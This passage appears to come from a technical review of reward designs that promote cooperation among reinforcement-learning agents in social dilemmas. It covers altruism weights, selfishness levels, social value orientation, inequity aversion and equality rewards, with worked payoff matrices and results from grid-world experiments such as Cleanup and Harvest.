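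In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort level, and everyone's benefit depends on the lowest one. Coordination remained poor even when all five players were prosocial and the benefit from effort was high. As with the lever in Escape Room, extra effort helps nobody while another player is doing less.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested grid worlds. In one, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents that move at random often come across mature plants and learn that waiting is worthwhile. It helped little in a grid-world Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. The chased agent usually ran into the stag without its partner and learned to avoid it, even if it was prosocial.

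The benefit also depends on the partner learning. If the partner hunts hares whatever the altruist does, the altruist hunts stags alone indefinitely and would do better being selfish.

### When altruism makes equilibria worse

Altruism can also keep a group in a bad equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies games in which players minimise costs and give the costs of others a weight between 0 and 1. It uses the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost.

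In their simplest example, players choose between two facilities, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. Suppose there are ten players with w = 1/2, and the facilities cost 1 and 20. If everyone uses the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch to the cheap one and save 1. But the other nine would then pay 20 between them instead of 18, and at w = 1/2 their extra cost of 2 counts as 1, which cancels the saving. Nobody has a reason to switch, so the group pays 20 when everyone could share the cheap facility for 1.

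In general, the worst equilibrium in these cost-sharing games can cost up to n/(1 − w) times the optimum. For ten players, this ratio is 10 if they are selfish and 20 if w = 1/2, and it grows without limit as w approaches 1. A utilitarian player never switches alone, however large the price difference, because opening a second facility always adds to the total cost.

The effect is milder in other games. In linear congestion games, where the cost of a road or machine rises in proportion to its use, the maximum ratio increases from 2.5 with selfish players to 3 with w = 1. In a class of games about building infrastructure, the maximum is 2 for any weight. In congestion games where everyone picks one resource from the same set, it falls from 4/3 to 1 for equilibria without randomisation.

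By contrast, Chen and colleagues' bounds for the best equilibria improve with altruism in both cost-sharing and congestion games, and reach the optimum at w = 1. So altruism makes good outcomes stable, but it may also stabilise bad ones, and then the result depends on where learning starts. All of these figures are worst cases over whole classes of games and do not predict what happens in a typical game.

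### How much altruism a game needs

The thresholds above apply to games with two players and two actions. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposed a measure for games of any size. It adds α times the group's total payoff to each player's payoff. The game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium.

The selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain to the group's loss, taken over all deviations from the best outcome that benefit the player who deviates. If several outcomes share the highest total, the selfishness level is the smallest of their results. In the running example, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 1. Because the player's own payoff is part of the total, this corresponds to w = α/(1 + α) = 1/2, the same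 threshold as before.

Group size affects the level differently in different games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with n players, where each cooperator gives up c and gives b to every other player, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With the values of b and c from the running example, it falls from 1 for two players to 1/3 for three and 1/17 for ten, because each act of cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game, where all contributions are multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally, the level rises with group size because each contributor gets back a smaller share. With a factor of 2, it is 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten.

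Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Cournot competition (a model of competing producers) and Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons. In Cournot competition, a firm that produces slightly more than the group optimum gains a little, but the group loses far less. The ratio of the firm's gain to the group's loss therefore has no upper limit, and only full utilitarian weight, w = 1, makes the optimum an equilibrium.

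A low selfishness level does not guarantee cooperation, because the measure requires only that one equilibrium be optimal. The Stag Hunt has a level of 0, although selfish agents may well end up hunting hares. In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) apply a stricter test and require cooperation to be dominant. In their scheme, each agent keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

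$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The (symmetrical) self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while resolving the dilemma. It is 2/3 in both the running example and the Stag Hunt with the payoffs used here. A high self-interest level means an easy dilemma, unlike a high selfishness level, which means a hard one.

The following table converts the different parameters to w for two players:

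| Source | What each agent maximises | w | Threshold in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | (1 − α) × own + α × other's | α/(1 − α) | α = 1/3 |
| Chen and colleagues | (1 − α) × own + α × total | α | α = 1/2 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own + α × total | α/(1 + α) | α = 1 |
| Willis and colleagues | s × own + (1 − s) × other's | (1 − s)/s | s = 2/3 |

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes neither measure. Rescaling only one agent's payoffs changes them, for the same reasons that apply to the utilitarian sum.

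In Willis and colleagues' scheme, agents sign a contract and hand over part of their payoffs. An altruistic reward changes what an agent learns from but not its payoff in the game. Both create the same incentives, but only the contract compensates agents for work the game doesn't reward.

Contracts can also have players give different shares of their payoff to different partners. Willis and colleagues describe two three-player Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a player either earns 1 by defecting or produces a total of 3 for others by cooperating. If the other two players split the 3, everyone has to give away 2/5 of their payoff to remove the incentive to defect. If the whole 3 goes to the next player in a circle, 1/4 is enough, provided each player gives it to the one whose cooperation benefits them.

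### Estimating the level in grid worlds

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level of Cleanup by training agents, because it cannot be calculated from the game's rules. They started with a single agent and added selfish agents one by one until the environment was full. Then they lowered s in steps and continued training the same agents at each step. The estimate is the largest s at which total reward is not significantly worse than the best achieved at any s. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish habits that they have to unlearn.

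With seven agents and five training runs, the average totals around the threshold were:

| Share kept, s | Weight on each other agent, w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. An agent that keeps a share of 0.29 still values its own payoff two and a half times as much as any single teammate's. The Clean Up estimate is somewhat fragile because the total at s = 0.29 counted as significantly worse with a p-value of 0.06, which would not have passed the more common cut-off of 0.05.

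In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only trained alone. Groups at the estimated level did better than groups with the full team reward in both environments. This agrees with the SocialJax result that half weight on others worked better than full weight in Cleanup, probably for the same reason. Agents that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

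After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and never picked an apple. Its payoff came entirely from its share of the others' apples. With an altruistic reward and no actual transfer, the same behaviour would have given it no payoff of its own.

A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma. Agents can eat mushrooms that benefit only themselves or ones that benefit everyone, and sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Each mushroom eaten makes more of its kind grow, so even a selfish agent does best by eating the kind that benefits everyone. Selfish agents learned this only when training added players gradually. Agents in a grid world can therefore defect because they haven't learned what is in their own interest, a problem that an altruism weight does not address.

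### Social Value Orientation as a target

Psychologists use the term Social Value Orientation (SVO) for a person's preferences about how to divide outcomes between themselves and others, and often express it as an angle. In the simplest version, an agent with angle φ maximises cos φ times its own payoff plus sin φ times the other's. This is equivalent to the altruistic reward with w = tan φ. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° is utilitarian and 90° is purely altruistic. The threshold in the running example is about 27°. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) also write SVO as a weighted sum and add a preference for equality to it.

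McKee and colleagues use the angle differently. They first calculate the angle of the payoffs that the agents actually received,

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where the numerator is the average payoff of the others. The agent then gets its own payoff minus a penalty for missing its target angle:

$$U_i = r_i - k\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\right|$$

(The original uses w for the penalty weight k, which is not the altruism weight.) In the running example, with k set to 0.1 per degree for illustration, the linear and target versions compare as follows:

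| Outcome | Own payoff, other's payoff | Angle | Linear, w = 1 | Target 45° | Target 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 45° | 6 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 1, 4 | 76° | 5 | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| Agent defects alone | 4, 1 | 14° | 5 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 45° | 4 | 2 | −2.5 |

With the linear reward, an agent at 45° always cooperates. With the target, it does best by matching the other agent, because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection hit the target exactly. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which two such agents may get stuck defecting.

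The angle depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, so the penalty is the same whether both agents earn 2 or both earn 200. An agent with a target of 90° can therefore reduce its penalty by earning less, even if no one else earns more. An agent with a target of 0° is penalized whenever the others earn anything, which makes it competitive, whereas an agent with w = 0 is indifferent to their payoffs.

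### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play 1,000-step episodes. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple.

In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, with four populations per target in each game. Each game also had 80 mixed populations, in which the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with standard deviations from about 6° to 11°. The table gives the average collective return and equality at the end of training. Equality is 1 when all agents receive the same amount and 0 when one agent receives everything.

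| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
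| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists had the highest return of any population in HarvestPatch but the lowest equality. Most of them left the apples to others, and a few ate nearly everything. The populations split this way because an agent can do well under this reward either by hitting its target and earning little or by accepting the penalty and eating a lot. McKee and colleagues compare this to the lazy agent problem. In the Cleanup experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, which used a linear reward, the most productive groups split in a similar way.

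In Cleanup, mixed populations averaging 75° had more than three times the return of uniform altruists and about twice the equality. Equality means little in the Cleanup populations whose return was close to zero. Returns varied a lot between populations, with standard deviations of 561 for the mixed populations and 235 for the uniform altruists.

Within mixed populations, the targets changed behaviour as intended. McKee and colleagues observed one successful population per game over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while they could still see apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch, and they stayed farther from other agents, which protected the patches from overuse. On average, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

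McKee and colleagues attribute the success of mixed populations to their diversity. Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But there were no uniform populations at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform altruists in average target as well as diversity, and a uniform target of 75° might have worked just as well. The two kinds can be compared at the same average target only at 45°, where the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch and both kinds failed in Cleanup. Comparing mixed populations with each other gives limited support for diversity. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median return when the average target was high (p = 0.03), but there was no clear effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30).

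## Penalising payoff differences

An altruism weight is the same whether the other agent is richer or poorer. With inequity aversion, it matters who is ahead. The agent receives its own payoff minus a penalty for each difference between its payoff and another agent's. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed this formula as a model of human players:

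$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The coefficient α (not the learning rate here) sets how heavily agent i is penalised for earning less than others, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Researchers often call these penalties envy and guilt. Dividing by n − 1 keeps their overall strength the same in groups of different sizes. The agent ignores inequality between other agents.

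With two players, the formula is an altruistic reward whose weight w changes sign depending on which player is ahead. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times the other's, so w = β/(1 − β). An agent that is behind has a negative weight, w = −α/(1 + α), so it gains when the other loses. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) suggests that guilt in this model may be better understood as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

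Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because a person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer opponent lose $1.25.

### What the model was built to explain

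Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people seem fair in some experiments and selfish in others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers, and most proposers offer 40% to 50%. When several responders compete for one offer, however, they accept very little.

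Public goods experiments, in which players can pay into a common pot, show a similar contrast. In studies with 1,042 participants in total, 73% contributed nothing in the final round, but in an experiment where players could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything they had.

The model explains both patterns with a mixture of selfish and inequity-averse people. An envious responder prefers nothing for both players to a very unequal split. Under competition, rejecting a low offer is pointless because another responder will accept it. In a public goods game, envious players stop contributing if others free-ride, but if they can punish free-riders, envy gives them a reason to do so at their own expense. Suppose that taking one unit from another player costs the punisher c. A single inequity-averse player can then hold n − 1 selfish players to full contributions if

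$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha)}$$

and if this player's guilt is strong enough to make contributing worthwhile when everyone else does.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of coefficients that fitted the ultimatum game. In this distribution, 40% of people have β = 0.6, 30% have β = 0.25 and 30% have β = 0, while α ranges from 0 to 4. With these coefficients and typical payoffs, only 2.6% of random groups of four could sustain contributions without punishment, but 61% could when punishment was available.

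The model fits the dictator game less well. In this game, one player decides how much money to give to another, and the model predicts a gift of either half or nothing. In one experiment, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the model would allow for such gifts if the guilt penalty rose more than proportionally with the lead.

### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

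In the running example, payoffs are unequal only when one player exploits the other, and the difference is then 3. The matrix changes as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 − 3α |
| Agent defects | 4 → 4 − 3β | 2 → 2 |

Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once β reaches (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3. This corresponds to w = 1/2, the same threshold as for an altruist facing a cooperator. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any α, because an agent facing a defector gets 2 by defecting and at most 1 by cooperating, or less if it is envious. Two agents with enough guilt therefore face a coordination problem like the Stag Hunt. A utilitarian reward avoids this problem by making cooperation dominant.

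Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects of the other. An agent with β above 1/3 does better by cooperating if the probability p that the other cooperates satisfies

$$p > \frac{1+3\alpha}{3(\alpha+\beta)}$$

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the general version for any Prisoner's Dilemma. With β = 0.6, p has to exceed 0.56 when there is no envy (α = 0), 0.83 when α = 1 and 0.94 when α = 4, so a very envious agent needs to be almost certain that its partner will cooperate.

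Against an opponent who moves at random, cooperating is better than defecting only if β exceeds α by more than 2/3. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by assuming that α is at least as large as β. Under that assumption, random play early in training favours defection, as it does for selfish agents. Two inequity-averse Q-learners may therefore settle on mutual defection even though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

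Envy can also make mutual defection an equilibrium in a game where it otherwise wouldn't be. In the Volunteer's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, a selfish agent volunteers if the other doesn't, because it gets 2 instead of 1. With envy, it gets 2 − 3α for volunteering, so it refuses if α is above 1/3.

The order of moves also matters. If the players in the running example move in turn and the second player has β above 1/3, the second player cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection. Even a selfish first player then does best by cooperating, which earns 3 instead of 2. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who moved simultaneously.

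### Comparing payoffs that arrive at different times

In a grid world, agents rarely receive payoffs at the same moment. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one three steps later, a step-by-step comparison finds inequality twice, although both have eaten the same amount. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, the preprint of their paper on Cleanup and Harvest, solved this by giving each agent a trace, a running total of its payoffs that fades over time:

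$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a further decay parameter. The moral reward compares traces instead of single payoffs:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\alpha\max(0,\,e_j^t-e_i^t) + \beta\max(0,\,e_i^t-e_j^t)\Big)$$

(The original has misprinted indices in the guilt term. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct version.) Each agent also observes every agent's trace.

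Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt coefficient, β, is not comparable with Fehr and Schmidt's 0.6, because the penalty recurs at every step until the trace has faded. Suppose γλ is 0.9 and one agent eats an apple while nobody else eats. Its lead is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, which adds up to 10. Ignoring discounting, its total guilt is 0.5 with β = 0.05, which is half the value of the apple, and 1 with β = 0.1, which would cancel the apple's value.

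### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. They tested guilt and envy separately and varied how many agents in the group had them.

Guilt helped agents in Cleanup, but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return was high. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its lead, because it creates apples for others to eat. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

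In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, whereas envy greatly increased the group's return, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined agents that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. Guilt works poorly in this game because it depends on the current arrangement of apples, which changes quickly.

A rough calculation shows why envious agents punish readily. A fine reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, so c is 0.02. By Fehr and Schmidt's condition, a single punisher in a group of five would need an α of only about 0.09. If an agent with α = 5 is level with three others and behind the fourth, fining the leader raises the agent's moral reward in the same step when the gap between their traces is more than about 4. The fine puts the agent slightly behind the other three but removes a larger shortfall against the leader.

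Hughes and colleagues also tested inequity penalties that were applied after a delay. Guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. Overharvesting creates a payoff gap at once, but its damage appears much later, when a learning algorithm can hardly connect it with its cause.

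Both solutions have drawbacks. In Harvest, the group lost so much to fines that its return was far below the value of the apples it ate. In Cleanup, most of the group had to be guilty, because guilty agents are easy to exploit. A reviewer of Hughes and colleagues' paper questioned the purpose of the method, since a designer who controls all the agents could train them on the total payoff instead, and one who controls only some of them would be making those agents exploitable. Another reviewer doubted that the results would hold beyond the selected games, but judged the paper more favourably after reading the reply.

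### Do people dislike inequality?

Part of the case for inequity aversion is that it describes how people behave, which economists have debated for more than twenty years. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin asked students to choose between 400 for each of two people and an unequal split of 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person. Anyone with even a little envy would choose the equal split, but 69% chose the unequal one. When the unequal split gave them only 375, half still chose it.

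Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel ran experiments with about 380 economics and business students. They concluded that people want to increase the group's total payoff and help whoever has least, and that they care about inequality only when reducing it also helps the worst-off.

Envious agents can lower a richer agent's payoff just to narrow the gap, which most of Charness and Rabin's students refused to do. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents ignored the button, but envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

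One reply to these experiments is that their results may depend on who took part. A later study found that people outside economics gave equality more weight, relative to the total payoff, than economists did. Fehr and Charness also compare studies that used the same test to sort people into types. Inequality-averse people made up 7% to 12% of student samples but 23% to 68% of samples from the general population, so no single figure describes how common inequality aversion is.

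Estimates of the coefficients vary too. A meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi combined 297 estimates from 41 articles:

| Experiments | Envy, α | Guilt, β |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.533 | 0.326 |
| Dictator games | 0.266 | 0.387 |
| Strategic games | 0.727 | 0.214 |

In dictator games, average guilt exceeds average envy, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. In strategic games, where each player's result depends on what the others do, average guilt is well below the 1/3 that the running example requires. People differ widely, though. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40% of people have guilt above 1/3, so only 16% of random pairs have two such members.

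Equal payoffs may not be fair when people have contributed different amounts. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, participants divided money they had produced through investments with different rates of return. About 44% favoured an equal split, 38% a split according to how much each had invested, and 18% a split according to what each had produced, including through luck. The reward used by Hughes and colleagues compares only payoffs. In Cleanup, an agent that has cleaned the river for a whole episode has the same low payoff as one that has stood still, so a guilty agent treats them alike.

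### Calibrating guilt from human data

Designers usually pick the coefficients by trying several values. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead tried to derive one from measurements of people. They used data on 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery while in a brain scanner. Sometimes the choice also determined a partner's payment, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

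Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness by 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this difference as a guilt weight. An earlier analysis of the brain images had linked this kind of guilt to the anterior insula, but the weight comes only from the happiness ratings.

They then trained two agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on a similar lottery task. An agent that chose the lottery paid a penalty equal to the guilt weight times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. The agents chose the safe option at the following rates:

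| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| Human participants | 48.4% |

The calibrated weight came closest to human behaviour, but this is weak evidence for the method. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with no guilt and with far more guilt than estimated. Mehta and Shah also trained each condition with only one random seed. The units don't match either, because the weight is estimated in points on a happiness scale but multiplies a payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same procedure would have given a weight of about 0.11.

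This penalty also differs from Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term because it compares the partner's payoff with what the partner could have expected, not with the agent's own payoff, and applies only if the agent caused the loss. The lottery task is not a social dilemma, so the experiment does not test whether a calibrated weight would produce cooperation.

### When the penalties stop agents eating

Inequity-averse agents have become a common baseline, for example in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Mohamed and colleagues re-tested the reward of Hughes and colleagues by training agents on it with PPO, and found that the agents' behaviour is sensitive to the coefficients. In Cleanup, agents with strong guilt, the penalty for being ahead of others, stopped eating apples and the group harvested nothing. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, because the trace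 of past rewards does not include the apples that will soon grow for the cleaner.

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, envy led the agents to almost stop harvesting or to fine each other, and the average return was −1,935. Each fine lowers the group's total return by 51, so this is equivalent to about 38 fines per episode with no apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy improved results in Harvest despite the fines, but they used a different algorithm, map and group size. The coefficients that produced the −1,935 return had performed best in trial runs, which suggests that tuning does little to prevent such failures.

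Mohamed and colleagues addressed the problem in Cleanup by adding expected future rewards to the traces. During training, agent i estimates how well off agent j is as

$$x_{ij}^t = e_{ij}^t + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j^{t+1})$$

Here e_ij is agent i's estimate of j's trace, based on i's model of its own rewards, and V_i(o_j) is the return i would expect in j's position. The fraction puts this expected return on the same scale as the trace. An agent that cleans the river now looks better off, because a less polluted river is expected to yield more apples. Groups trained this way produced more in Cleanup than inequity-averse agents that saw the others' true payoffs, and the poorest agent earned more than twice as much.

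The correction depends on agents seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15-cell window, cooperation collapsed. The estimates of current payoffs were as accurate as before, but the expected returns now came from views of different parts of the map, so agents reacted to differences that did not exist. Removing the expected returns partly restored cooperation. Agents that knew the true payoffs also stopped cooperating when expected returns were added.

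### Agents with unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain if some players benefited more from it than others. The running example shows why. If agent A's payoffs are ten times as large, mutual cooperation gives A 30 and B 3. By defecting, B raises its own payoff to 4 and cuts A's to 10. With envy, B's reward is 3 − 27α for cooperating and 4 − 6α for defecting, so B gains more from defecting on a cooperator as its envy increases.

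Demir and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

Their remedy is to rescale each agent's trace to its own range before comparing it with others. The lowest value of the agent's trace so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so a trace halfway between them becomes 0.5. In the matrix above, rescaling each agent's worst payoff to 0 and its best to 1 gives both agents 2/3 for mutual cooperation, which no longer triggers envy or guilt. But the agent's own reward keeps its original scale, so the coefficients need adjusting. Exploitation now produces a difference of 1, so A needs a β above 10 to prefer cooperating with a cooperator, and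 B needs a β above 1. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give each agent its own multiplier for the penalties, intended to hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard.

They combined both changes with a third, in which agents learn the traces of visible agents directly and pass on their latest estimates of the others' traces. In Harvest, both types of agent then kept collecting apples and attacked each other less. In the game Coins, an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, even though one earned three times as much per coin. The range still depends on each agent's experience, which is a weakness. An agent that has only ever earned a little appears to be doing as well as it can whenever it matches its previous best.

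## Rewarding equal payoff ratios

Inequity aversion adjusts an agent's own payoff. Tennant and colleagues tried a reward that measures only how equal the two payoffs are. In each round against an opponent O, their "Virtue-equality" agent M receives

$$E_M = 1-\frac{|r_M-r_O|}{r_M+r_O}$$

The name refers to virtue ethics, in which a moral agent acts in line with virtues such as fairness. The reward still depends on an action's results, so Tennant and colleagues class it as consequentialist.

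They describe the formula as a two-agent variation of the Gini coefficient. With two agents, the Gini formula given earlier counts the single payoff difference twice, so

$$G = \frac{2\,|r_M-r_O|}{4\,(r_M+r_O)} = \frac{|r_M-r_O|}{2\,(r_M+r_O)}$$

With two agents, G is only 1/2 even when one agent gets everything, because its maximum for n agents is 1 − 1/n. Doubling G makes it range from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a measure of equality. Because of the doubling, exploitation in the running example scores 0.4 here but 0.7 on the formula used by Hughes and colleagues.

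The reward also equals twice the poorer agent's share of the total payoff. After an equal split, each agent has half, so the reward is 1. When one agent exploits the other, the poorer one gets 1 out of 5, so the reward is 0.4.

The formula treats both agents' payoffs the same way, so an agent receives a reward of 0.4 whether it gets 4 and the other gets 1 or the other way round. Two equality agents therefore receive the same reward in every cell of the matrix, and their interests never conflict.

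### Matching the other agent

The running example changes as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 1 | 1 → 0.4 |
| Agent defects | 4 → 0.4 | 2 → 1 |

An equality agent always maximizes its reward by making the same move as the other agent. Against a steady cooperator, it should learn to cooperate, although defecting would raise its game payoff from 3 to 4. Against a steady defector, it should learn to defect, which protects it from the exploitation that a utilitarian agent would be open to.

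When an equality agent plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and chance determines which one they reach. The agent is indifferent between them because both give the maximum reward of 1. Inequity-averse agents with enough guilt also have two equilibria, but they get a higher reward in the cooperative one (3 instead of 2).

Cooperating and defecting both earn 0.7 on average against an opponent who moves at random, so random play early in training does not break the tie. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" leaves the transformed matrix unchanged. Two equality agents that start with all entries at zero should therefore learn to defect about as often as they learn to cooperate, and Tennant and colleagues' agents did defect on each other in half of their runs.

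Reciprocity does not give an equality agent a reason to cooperate either. Tit for tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's previous move, gives a patient selfish agent such a reason, because steady cooperation earns 3 per round and steady defection earns only 2. An equality agent gets a reward of 1 per round in both cases.

Even with a cooperative partner, an equality agent may learn slowly. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns the agent 0.6(2p − 1) more than defecting. This difference is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.3 at p = 0.75, whereas for a utilitarian agent it is 1 at any p. The equality agent therefore gets little guidance until its partner's behaviour has settled. This may be why Tennant and colleagues' agents needed more than 10,000 rounds to cooperate reliably with cooperative partners.

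The formula also removes differences between games. The Stag Hunt used here has the same T and S as the running example, so its transformed matrix is identical, although mutual cooperation gives each hunter 5 and mutual defection only 2.

### Dependence on the zero point

Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change the best responses of selfish, utilitarian, altruistic or inequity-averse agents. The payoff-ratio reward, however, changes considerably:

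| Added to every payoff | T, R, P, S | Both cooperate | Both defect | One exploits the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +96 | 100, 99, 98, 97 | 1 | 1 | 0.985 |
| 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1 | undefined | −2 |
| −3 | 1, 0, −1, −2 | undefined | 1 | 4 |
| −5 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Adding 96 to the payoffs leaves the agent almost no reason to avoid exploitation. Subtracting 1 reduces the reward for exploitation to 0, which is the reward whenever the poorer agent gets nothing, however little the richer one gets. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses the same reward with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, the reward is 1 higher for matching the other agent's move than for not matching it, compared with 0.6 higher in the running example.

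The reward is undefined when both payoffs are zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Negative payoffs can make the formula reward inequality. In the last row, all payoffs are losses, as in the traditional story about prison sentences. The sum in the denominator is then negative, so inequality raises the reward above 1 and the agent does best by choosing the opposite move from the other agent.

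A penalty based on differences has none of these problems. In every row, the payoff gap under exploitation is 3, and an inequity-averse agent needs a guilt coefficient of at least 1/3 to cooperate with a cooperator.

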